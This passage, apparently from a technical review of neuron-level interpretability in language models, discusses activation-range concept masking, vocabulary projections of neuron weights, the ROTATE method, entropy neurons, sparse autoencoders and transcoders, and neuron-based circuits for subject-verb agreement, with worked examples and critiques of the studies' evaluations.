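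A measure that counts only how many activations the list explains would favour the five descriptions. So would a measure that scores the list by its best description, since the list still includes the original and each added description is another chance of a higher score. Only a measure that also counts false positives would reveal the damage. Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall, but only for single descriptions.

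The scores for PRISM and NeuronScope rate descriptions one at a time, so they don't measure how well a neuron's full list predicts its activations. One test would be to give the simulator the whole list and ordinary text, then compare its accuracy with what it achieves using a single description of the same total length. That description should be the best of as many attempts as the list took. Removing descriptions from the list one by one would then show whether each contributes anything.

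### Concepts as ranges of activation

PRISM and NeuronScope both treat a strong activation as a sign that one of several triggers is present, but they don't use its exact size to tell which. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that the size helps identify the concept. For example, a neuron's activation might usually be near 2 for texts about sport and near 5 for texts about business.

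Their method, NeuronLens, begins with texts that already have labels, such as news stories sorted into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. For each unit and each label, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations, and assigns the label the range

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ].

If the activations follow a bell curve, this range contains about 98.8% of them. To remove a concept, the researchers set the unit to zero only when its activation is in that concept's range. The usual method, masking the whole unit, sets it to zero every time.

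The experiments used BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, each fine-tuned on the classification tasks, and the base model Llama-3.2-3B. None of these is a chat model. Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the vectors that pass between layers, not an MLP neuron. The table shows how many percentage points Llama's accuracy fell when 30% of the coordinates in its second-to-last layer were masked.

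| Dataset | Target concept, whole units | Target concept, ranges | Other concepts, whole units | Other concepts, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Masking a range removes the target concept about as thoroughly as masking the whole unit, with less damage to other concepts and to the model's general ability to predict text. With news topics, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 when the researchers masked ranges and to 12.8 when they masked whole units.

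But the separation is far from complete. Accuracy on the other news topics still fell by almost half from its initial 100%. Masking a range also changes fewer activations, which would reduce side effects even if the ranges had no special connection with the concepts.

The overlap between ranges helps explain the remaining damage. If two concepts have equal standard deviations, their ranges are separate only when their means are at least 5σ apart. With means 2σ apart, about 69% of the activations for one concept fall within the range for the other. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as limited, and their figures for BERT mostly support this. For Llama, however, the overlap was below a quarter in fewer than 5% of the comparisons between emotions and above three quarters in about 42%. For news topics, the figures were 18% and 28%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't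 fully separate the concepts.

The number of meanings again depends on the set-up, because each unit receives one range per label. That gives it four ranges for the news stories and 14 for the encyclopedia categories. The method can find only the meanings that the labels name. In one check, the researchers asked a language model what texts from the middle and the edges of a unit's ranges had in common, but the model had to choose from the dataset's labels. If the unit also responded to recipes or French, neither the ranges nor this check would reveal it.

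Even well-separated ranges would not show that an activation on ordinary text indicates the labelled concept. Suppose 1% of ordinary text is about sport, and the range for sport contains 98.8% of texts about sport and 60% of all other texts. Then fewer than 2% of the texts in that range are about sport, even if the ranges for the other news topics do not overlap with it.

Another difficulty in applying the idea to MLP neurons in a chat model would be that a mean and a standard deviation describe their activations poorly. A coordinate of the residual stream is the sum of contributions from thousands of neurons, and such sums tend to follow bell curves. But a gated neuron's activation is the product of two readings, and it is often close to zero, with occasional large values of either sign. The ranges would therefore have to be measured in some other way, and separately for each polarity.

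## Reading a neuron from its weights

A neuron's weight vectors have as many entries as the residual stream, so researchers can compare them directly with the vectors that the model uses for tokens, without running any text. The output vector w_down is the natural starting point, because the neuron adds a multiple of it to the residual stream. Applying the unembedding matrix to w_down alone gives the neuron's vocabulary projection:

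z_t = u_t · w_down

Here u_t is the unembedding vector of token t, and z_t is the amount that one unit of activation adds to that token's score. In Llama-3.1-8B, this turns 4,096 weights into 128,256 values of z_t, one per token, and a researcher reads the tokens with the highest and lowest values.

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of five words, all equally likely before the neuron adds its output. The neuron's output vector is (1, −0.5).

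| Token | Unembedding vector | Score z | Probability at activation 0.5 | Probability at activation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | 2 | 34.6% | 7.1% |
| puppy | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 27.0% | 9.1% |
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 21.0% | 11.7% |
| the | (1, 2) | 0 | 12.7% | 19.4% |
| tax | (−1, 2) | −2 | 4.7% | 52.6% |

The neuron promotes words for pets when its activation is positive and "tax" when it is negative. The probability of "the" falls from 20% to 12.7%, although its score is zero, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. The example ignores the normalisation step before the unembedding, which matters for some neurons.

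### Output vectors as updates

The idea comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They treated an MLP layer's output as a sum of updates, one per neuron. Each update multiplies the probability of token t, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, by

exp(a × z_t)

where a is the activation. The score z_t is the same for every input, while a changes with the text but is the same for every token.

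To test whether people could interpret the scores, the researchers took ten random output vectors from each layer of GPT-2 and of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. In GPT-2, they matched 37% of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. One GPT-2 vector promoted "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". Splitting a layer's output into neurons helped, because the projection of the whole output was much harder to read.

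Geva and colleagues concluded that these layers work mainly by promoting tokens. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) qualified this conclusion in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They studied five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random weights and found that neurons that promote a small set of tokens became more common after the middle of the network. In the last layers, neurons that suppress a small set became much more common. They also found neurons that divide the vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the rest.

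The same multiplication works on input vectors, where a high score suggests that the neuron responds to a token's direction in the residual stream. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, applied it to w_up for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in under eight seconds on one graphics card. One neuron's top tokens included "dog", "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. With that neuron's activation held at 145, the chat model always talked about dogs when asked about its favourite animal. Davies chose 145 as an arbitrarily high value, so the neuron may have a weaker effect on ordinary text.

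A "California" neuron promoted that word only at strongly negative activations. This can happen because Davies read the neuron's input vector, and a gated neuron's output vector can point the opposite way. The method found a neuron for Sherlock Holmes but none for Dumbledore, only a more general one for wizards.

### Heavy tails

Reading token lists by hand is slow (Geva and colleagues' annotators needed 8.5 minutes per vector), so a number that picks out the promising vectors is useful. The usual choice is kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare, extreme values:

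kurtosis = average of ((z_t − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the vocabulary. The 3 makes the kurtosis of a bell curve zero. Raising the deviations to the fourth power gives a few very high or very low scores a large influence.

Take a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens in which some tokens have a score of 1 and the others have a score of 0:

| Tokens with a score of 1 | Kurtosis |
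|---|---|
| 10 | 95 |
| 20 | 45 |
| 200 | 0.25 |
| 500 | −2 |

If a concept corresponds to about ten tokens, a neuron that promotes one concept has a kurtosis of 95, while a neuron that promotes 20 concepts equally has a kurtosis close to that of a bell curve. This is why a heavy-tailed projection is treated as a sign of a single coherent concept.

The inference can fail in both directions. Ten tokens from two unrelated subjects also give a kurtosis of 95, because the formula ignores what the tokens mean. A neuron that promotes every token beginning with a space has a clear function but low kurtosis.

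Avrahamy and colleagues tested the connection on neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that Hong and colleagues had linked to specific concepts. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. The test is partly circular, because these neurons were already known for their coherent vocabulary projections. But kurtosis does reflect something the model learns, since in OLMo-2-7B it was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, most of all in the middle and final layers.

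### ROTATE

If a polysemantic neuron's vector is a mixture of several directions, each with a high kurtosis, a search might recover them one at a time. Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, does this separately for each weight vector w:

1. Start with a random vector h and use it to reflect w, which gives a new vector v of the same length.
2. Project v onto the vocabulary and compute the kurtosis of the scores.
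3. Adjust h by gradient descent, for up to 3,000 steps, to raise the kurtosis while keeping v close to w.
4. Save v as a "vocabulary channel" and mask the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis.
5. Repeat from a new random h, for 50 channels in all.

The reflection is

v = wR, with R = I − 2hhᵀ / |h|²

The reflection reverses the part of w that lies along h and leaves the rest unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search learns only the 4,096 entries of h, instead of the almost 17 million in a general 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The search can still reach every direction, because a single reflection can turn any vector into any other vector of the same length. Two reflections, which together make a rotation, gave practically identical results.

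The search minimises

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards a heavy-tailed projection, and the rest penalises any deviation from the direction of w. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Without the penalty, the search could return any direction with high kurtosis, even one unrelated to the neuron.

Masking keeps the search from finding the same channel again. The best-performing configuration masks every token whose score is more than four standard deviations from the mean. After 20 rounds on neurons from Gemma-2-2B-it, the channels accounted for 78% of the original vector's length with masking and 19% without it. The method also masks "glitch tokens" from the start. These tokens rarely appeared in training, and their abnormal vectors would otherwise attract the search.

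Four runs from different random starting points found similar channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs. A check of 20 Gemma neurons was less reassuring. In it, 97.1% of the channels' top 50 tokens were outside the neuron's own top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this to mean that ROTATE finds tokens that a direct projection misses. But randomly chosen tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000, so these tokens rank only slightly higher than chance under the neuron's full vector. Tests on text are therefore needed to show whether the channels describe the neuron.

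### One neuron, two functions

The channels help explain the activations of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, which are positive on technical text about plus and minus signs or comparisons and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found an "until" channel in both input vectors. On these phrases, the gate opens, but the residual stream points against the "until" channel in w_up, so the activation is negative.

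Some channels in the output vector have extreme positive scores for tokens such as "negative" and "positive", while others have extreme negative scores for "wasn't", "until" and "wait". A negative activation reverses the signs, so the neuron promotes "until" and "wait" when the text is about delay. The direction of the longer tail, or skewness, therefore shows which activation sign promotes which tokens.

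### Tests on two chat models

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. ROTATE found the channels without using any text. A language model then described each channel from its top 50 tokens and from texts that strongly activated it.

For the faithfulness test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that matched a channel's description and 40 unrelated ones. The channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the matching sentences. For the completeness test, a judge saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and five channel descriptions, four of which came from other neurons. The judge had to pick the description of the neuron's best-aligned channel. The baselines replaced the channels with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features most similar to the neuron's weights.

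| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, SAE features | 0.45–0.49 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Faithfulness, chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, SAE features | 0.40–0.44 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.42–0.49 |
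| Completeness, chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did better than the SAE features everywhere, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. After correction for lucky guesses, completeness scores of 0.49 to 0.60 mean the judge recognised the right channel for about 36% to 50% of the texts. Avrahamy and colleagues' conclusion that the channels cover most of a neuron's strong activations is therefore too strong.

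A simpler method, which repeatedly takes the top 50 tokens of the raw projection and masks them, did far worse on 20 Gemma neurons, with a faithfulness of 0.10 and a completeness of 4%. The completeness figure is odd, since even useless descriptions should score about 20%.

The researchers also removed single channels from w_gate. Removing the channel most aligned with a text brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. The drop is partly a result of the arithmetic, because removing a channel v lowers the gate reading in proportion to v · x, and the researchers had assigned each text to the channel with the largest v · x. The small effect of removing other channels is better evidence that the channels are separate.

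On the output side, they inserted a scaled-up copy of w_down in place of a token in a prompt that asks the model to repeat words, and counted the words it produced. Removing a channel before the insertion made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% rarer, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more common on average. This shows what the model can decode from the vector, but not how the neuron affects an ordinary reply, where its contribution is one of thousands.

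### Whole-neuron descriptions

To describe whole neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues merged the descriptions of 25 channels from each input vector into at most 50 words per polarity. They compared the results with Choi and colleagues' database for 150 neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A judge read an activating text and chose the description that explained it better. In most comparisons, ROTATE's descriptions won two to three times as often as the activation-based ones. Their lead over the database was largest on texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, where they won 63% to 69% of the time. On the strongest activations in the Pile, they nearly tied with a simpler baseline that combined top texts with the raw vocabulary projection.

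The judge's instructions favoured long lists, because a description was supposed to win if at least one of its themes fitted the text, and the judge was told to ignore themes that didn't. For neuron L12/N496, the text was about a dining room on a cruise ship, and the neuron was active on "the". The winning description listed the word "the", workplace interactions, code overrides, resilience, logins, compass directions and possibly female names, among other things. Such a list is likely to match something in almost any text, so the comparison shows that ROTATE's descriptions cover more of a neuron's activations, but not that they are more accurate overall.

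### Directions outside the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection assumes that a neuron's vectors use the same directions as the unembedding matrix. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this assumption the method's main limitation. It is weakest in early layers, whose output passes through many more layers before reaching the unembedding. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that direct readings of early layers are unreliable and that frequent tokens dominate early predictions.

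The problem can persist halfway through a chat model. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) applied the unembedding directly to the residual stream at layer 12 of 24, and at most 1.4% of the resulting predictions were acceptable. A learned linear correction raised this to about 64%, so the residual stream contained the information in a form that the unembedding couldn't decode directly.

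Even late layers can use directions that don't show up when projected onto the vocabulary. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) studied how models count items in a list. A linear probe recovered the count from averaged internal vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but applying the unembedding to the same vectors gave the right number at most 23.4% of the time. A neuron that wrote the count in the directions the probe used would have a meaningless token list.

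ROTATE shares this limitation, as Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its faithfulness was about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8, compared with 0.71 in layer 18. Gemma showed no such drop, with scores between 0.43 and 0.47 in every layer tested. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, which may make its early layers easier to read this way.

Some neurons act on attention instead of on tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that make an attention head in a later layer attend only to the first token of the text. Attending to that token contributes almost nothing, so these neurons effectively switch the head off. They found these neurons, which a vocabulary projection would have missed, by comparing output vectors with the weights of attention heads.

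### Entropy neurons

The final normalisation step gives neurons another way to affect the output. It divides the residual stream by its overall size before the unembedding, so a neuron can shrink every token's score by making the stream longer. Suppose the stream has length 3 and the three leading tokens have scores 5, 3 and 0. If a neuron adds a vector of length 4 in a perpendicular direction that the unembedding ignores, the stream's length becomes 5. Normalisation then reduces the scores to three fifths of their previous values, which gives 3, 1.8 and 0.

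| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 87.6% | 3 | 74.0% |
| B | 3 | 11.9% | 1.8 | 22.3% |
| C | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 3.7% |

Some neurons make the model less confident without changing how it ranks tokens. Entropy is the standard measure of this uncertainty, so Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons. The first one they noticed had one of the longest output vectors in GPT-2 Medium but the least varied effect on token scores of any neuron. Its effects on different tokens are nearly equal, but sorting them would still produce a top 30 that someone might try to interpret.

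Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen directions in its residual stream that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, and its entropy neurons write almost entirely to these. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation factor change and once holding it fixed. Holding it fixed removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found similar neurons in models up to LLaMA2 7B.

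One such neuron in GPT-2 Small becomes more active when a passage repeats. Preventing this rise cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, since it makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the damage from confident mistakes.

Stolfo and colleagues also described token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is. One in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to overall token frequencies, because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur. A researcher who had only the weights would probably have guessed the opposite effect.

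Later work supports the basic mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 models with versions fine-tuned to work without normalisation. Disabling the top three of these neurons in a normal GPT-2 Small gave it the same entropy as the version without normalisation, but a 2% difference in loss remained, so other mechanisms must also be involved.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, then asked for the same fact. Disabling entropy neurons made the models somewhat more likely to copy the false answer. In Phi-1.5, it made the model switch to the false answer in 2.5% of the cases where it had previously given neither that answer nor the learned one, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were disabled. The model switched in only 0.4% of the cases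 where it had given the learned answer. *INTRYGUE* (2026) notes that earlier evidence linking entropy neurons to copying came from exact or short repetitions, and these prompts are also repetitive.

Tighidet and colleagues found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have shorter output vectors than other neurons, unlike those in GPT-2. In a gated model, however, the length of the output vector (w_down) is partly arbitrary. This affects the main comparison with chat models, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). The paper found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, and concluded that they don't explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. But it searched only the quarter of neurons with the longest output vectors, so it may have missed the relevant ones in Llama.

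### When the neuron is active

A neuron's weights determine how it responds to any given residual stream, but not which streams occur in practice. If a gate vector matches "until", we still can't tell from the weights how often the gate opens, or whether the dot product with w_up is also large when it does. Finding out requires text, or at least a sample of the vectors that text produces.

The tokens a neuron affects can also give the wrong idea of when it is active. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that suppress tokens for years, such as "1970", yet are active far more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't. The researchers suggest that these neurons moderate a prediction that is plausible but uncertain.

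For neuron L22/N1939 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activating texts were more informative than its weights. ROTATE's description mentioned organisational systems, financial elements, archives, alphabets and measurements of volume. The baseline that also used the neuron's top activating texts described code for controlling media players, and the judge preferred that description for a text containing media player commands.

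## Neurons compared with learned features

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to describe from either its exemplars or its weights. Many researchers therefore replaced neurons with newly trained units, called features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported results that seemed to justify the change. They looked for the units that Pythia-70M, a small base model, uses to choose between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Crowdworkers also rated the features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

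However, they defined a neuron broadly, as any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, including those with no nonlinearity acting on them. The comparison gives different results when it uses the activations inside the MLP.

### How an SAE and a transcoder work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites one of the model's internal vectors, x, as follows:

f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

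The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each unit in the dictionary, and g is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The vectors b_pre, b_enc and b are learned offsets. Each f_i is the activation of unit i, and v_i is the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction. The error ε is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. The language model itself stays frozen while training adjusts the SAE to minimise

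loss = |ε|² + λ × sparsity penalty

where the penalty grows with the activity of the units and λ sets its weight.

Researchers hoped that if superposition makes neurons polysemantic, a dictionary larger than the layer could give every feature its own unit. In the earlier example with baseball, chemistry and law in two neurons, an SAE could have three units, each with one of the feature directions as both its encoder row and its output direction, and all offsets at zero. On a text about baseball, only the baseball unit is active, and it reconstructs the vector exactly.

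However, features that occur together still interfere with each other. On a text about both baseball and chemistry, this SAE reconstructs only half of the vector.

SAEs describe a vector at one point in the network, but not how an MLP layer computes it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that an SAE feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and they propose transcoders to make features easier to trace through the layer. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output through a wide layer of sparsely active units, so it can replace the whole layer. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. A later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, takes the input of one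 MLP and predicts contributions to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones.

Researchers can rarely check a learned dictionary against the correct directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does so with a model in which each MLP output is, by design, the sum of a few neurons' output vectors. A transcoder's directions were 52.6% more similar to the true vectors than an SAE's, and its reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower. Because the true units in this model are neurons, the test can't show whether either method would find features that a layer spreads over many neurons.

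### The cost of a dictionary

Every model, and usually every layer, needs its own dictionary. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes transcoders with 163,840 units each and notes that training can take billions of tokens. At that width, a transcoder for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B would have about 1.3 billion weights, more than seven times as many as the MLP it approximates.

The reconstruction is also imperfect. Marks and colleagues found that the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in their SAEs. They included the errors in their circuits as extra nodes, and removing the residual-stream error nodes severely reduced the model's performance. The apparent explanation in terms of features therefore depended partly on errors that nobody had interpreted.

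A sparse autoencoder can learn the wrong units, because its sparsity penalty has no direct connection with what the model does. In feature splitting, several narrow units replace a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate units for commas, full stops and question marks but no general unit for punctuation, even though punctuation may be the category the model uses.

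Feature absorption leaves gaps in a broad unit. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses the example of Asia and India. Suppose the model represents Asia by a direction w₁ and India by a perpendicular direction w₂, both of length 1, so that a text about India produces w₁ + w₂. Two dictionaries can reconstruct this vector perfectly:

| Dictionary | Active units on a text about India | Total activation |
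|---|---|---|
| One unit for Asia, one for India | Asia at 1, India at 1 | 2 |
| One unit for Asia except India, one for India and Asia together | the combined unit at 1.41 | 1.41 |

A penalty on total activation favours the second dictionary, in which the "Asia" unit does not activate on India. Someone who looked only at that unit's exemplars would see Asian countries and probably not notice that India was missing. Shi and colleagues attribute the general form of this argument to Chanin and colleagues. They report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries.

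To measure absorption, researchers use a simple task, such as recognising the first letter of a word. They train a classifier on the model's vectors and look for words that the classifier gets right but the main SAE unit for that letter misses. If another active unit points in the classifier's direction, they count the word as absorbed. This test uses the classifier as the standard, but Shi and colleagues caution that a dictionary can disagree with a list of expected features and still describe the model correctly.

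### The agreement benchmark

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and SAE features on the grammatical task that Marks and colleagues used, but in the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Each example pairs an unfinished sentence with a version in which the subject is changed from singular to plural, or the reverse.

| Variant | Sentence and next verb | Paired sentence and next verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents … are | The parent … is |
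| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers … like | The athlete that the manager … likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like … does | The athletes that the managers like … do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars … have | The secretary near the cars … has |

For each variant, they chose the units of a circuit using 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others. The measure of performance, m, is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. Two ratios then show how well a circuit accounts for m:

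faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

The researchers compute m(circuit) with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation, m(rest) with the circuit's units fixed instead, and m(none) with all units fixed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every unit at its average. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. If m is 1.2 with only the rest working, completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05.

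### Integrated gradients and RelP

Intervening on every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so the researchers estimated each unit's influence from gradients and put the highest-scoring units in the circuit. A gradient measures how fast m changes when an activation changes slightly, so it can be misleading for a large change. Suppose m rises by 1 for each unit of activation up to 2 and then stays flat. If the activation is 4 in the original sentence and 0 in the paired one, the neuron adds 2 to m. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so multiplying it by the difference in activation gives a score of zero.

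Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along the path between the two activations:

score = (a − a′) × average gradient between a′ and a

Here a is the activation in the original sentence and a′ is the activation in the paired sentence. In the example, the gradient is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the other half, so the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is correct. Arora and colleagues approximated the average with 10 steps, each requiring a backward pass. The method is slow, and earlier work had found it noisy in deep models.

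RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It multiplies the difference in activation by a gradient from a replacement model, which has exactly the same outputs as the original but simpler gradients. The changes are as follows:

- In each normalisation step, the number that the vector is divided by counts as a constant.
- In attention, the weights that determine how much each position contributes count as constants.
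- SiLU(g) equals g × σ(g), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), and σ(g) counts as a constant.
- Where two readings multiply each other, as in a gated neuron, the gradient is halved.

The two contributions to a gated neuron are halved because they would otherwise add up to twice its activation. For example, a neuron with a gate reading of 2 and a second reading of −3 has an activation of 0.88 × 2 × (−3) = −5.28. With 0.88 held constant, the gradient is 0.88 × (−3) for the gate reading and 0.88 × 2 for the second reading. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives −5.28 both times, for a total of −10.56. Without halving, the score of any path would double each time it passed through an MLP.

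Arora and colleagues take the gradient on the original sentence of each pair, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes it on the altered one, which corresponds to inserting original activations into the altered run.

### Two changes that closed the gap

The first change was to measure neurons just before the MLP's down projection. Earlier work had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the projection. With integrated gradients used in both cases, this change accounts for the hundredfold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier. Part of the reason is that high-scoring output coordinates were heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while high-scoring neurons were spread more evenly over the network's depth. The neurons' scores also varied more, so a few neurons accounted for a larger part of the total effect.

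With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP only slightly improved the circuits for SAEs trained on MLP outputs and did not improve those for SAEs trained on the residual stream.

Neuron activations remained far sparser than MLP outputs, and competitive with SAE features, in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, circuits built from neuron activations were still smaller than those built from the alternatives when the researchers selected units without the paired sentences, and when they set excluded units to zero instead of their average values.

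RelP may matter less in other settings. On a separate benchmark for larger components, such as attention heads and whole MLPs, its average error was 0.08, the same as that of a simpler gradient method, while two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16. *RelP* (2025), which introduced the method under this name, also found that removing a few SAE features in a Pythia model did as much damage as removing hundreds of neurons. It followed Marks and colleagues' procedure, so better attribution scores alone did not close the gap between neurons and SAE features there. The difference might come from where the neurons were measured, the older ungated architecture, or both.

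### What 200 neurons explain

The agreement result undermines one argument against neurons, that a model's behaviour involves too many of them to study. It doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has only one meaning. A neuron that tracks plural subjects in these sentences could also respond to recipes in other text, and this wouldn't change its benchmark score.

The templates also narrow the task. Fixing a neuron at its average over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit has to account only for the difference between singular and plural. Attention works normally in the test of MLP neurons, so the 200 neurons do not carry out the whole task on their own. A neuron is counted separately at each token position, so L19/N12056 appears three times in the circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the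 cars".

The available descriptions can be of little help, as they were for a larger, 500-unit version of that circuit. Arora and colleagues looked up its neurons in Choi and colleagues' database and then read the exemplars themselves.

| Neuron | Database description, shortened | Pattern the researchers saw in the exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| L17/N4140+ | Words indicating qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |
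| L19/N12056− | Direct references to objects or concepts | Plural subjects in English |
| L30/N11158+ | Occurrences of "it" and "may" | The English pronoun "it", as part of a neuron for singular nouns and pronouns |

None of the three descriptions mentions grammatical number. The researchers knew what to look for, and they may have read the task into ambiguous exemplars. Also, the database describes the instruction-tuned model, while the circuit comes from the base model.

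*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) assigns clearer roles to neurons in a smaller model, Pythia-1B. It identifies 18 neurons and one attention head that carry subject-verb agreement. Ten neurons at the subject amplify information about its number, the head moves this information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there affect the verb. Some of these eight promote the correct form, while others seem to work against it. The paper does not present this as the complete mechanism, since another attention head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

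Even when the right neurons have been identified, a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many for a person to interpret easily, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. The number of connections adds to the difficulty. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### How well SAE features separate concepts

A direct way to test a unit's meaning is to check whether its activations distinguish between concepts. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) applied such a test to Gemma-2-2B and to an 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They used five datasets with labelled categories, such as types of news or parts of speech.

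One study began with the 80 units that had the highest average activation for each category. In Gemma, the four parts of speech shared about 38% of their top units. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of about 16,000 features, the shared portion fell to about 18%.

But a unit shared by two categories can still distinguish them if it is, say, weakly active for one and strongly active for the other. The researchers therefore compared the full distributions of activations. Their separability score for a unit is 0 if its distributions are identical for all categories and 1 if they don't overlap. The table shows the average scores for Gemma.

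| Units | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | Encyclopedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own coordinates | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

The SAE features did better on every dataset, and the wider SAE did better than the narrower one. However, the scoring rule somewhat favors SAE features, because a unit automatically scores 1 if all its activations come from a single category. This can easily happen to a sparse unit that is active on only a few texts, but it rarely happens to a coordinate that is active on all of them.

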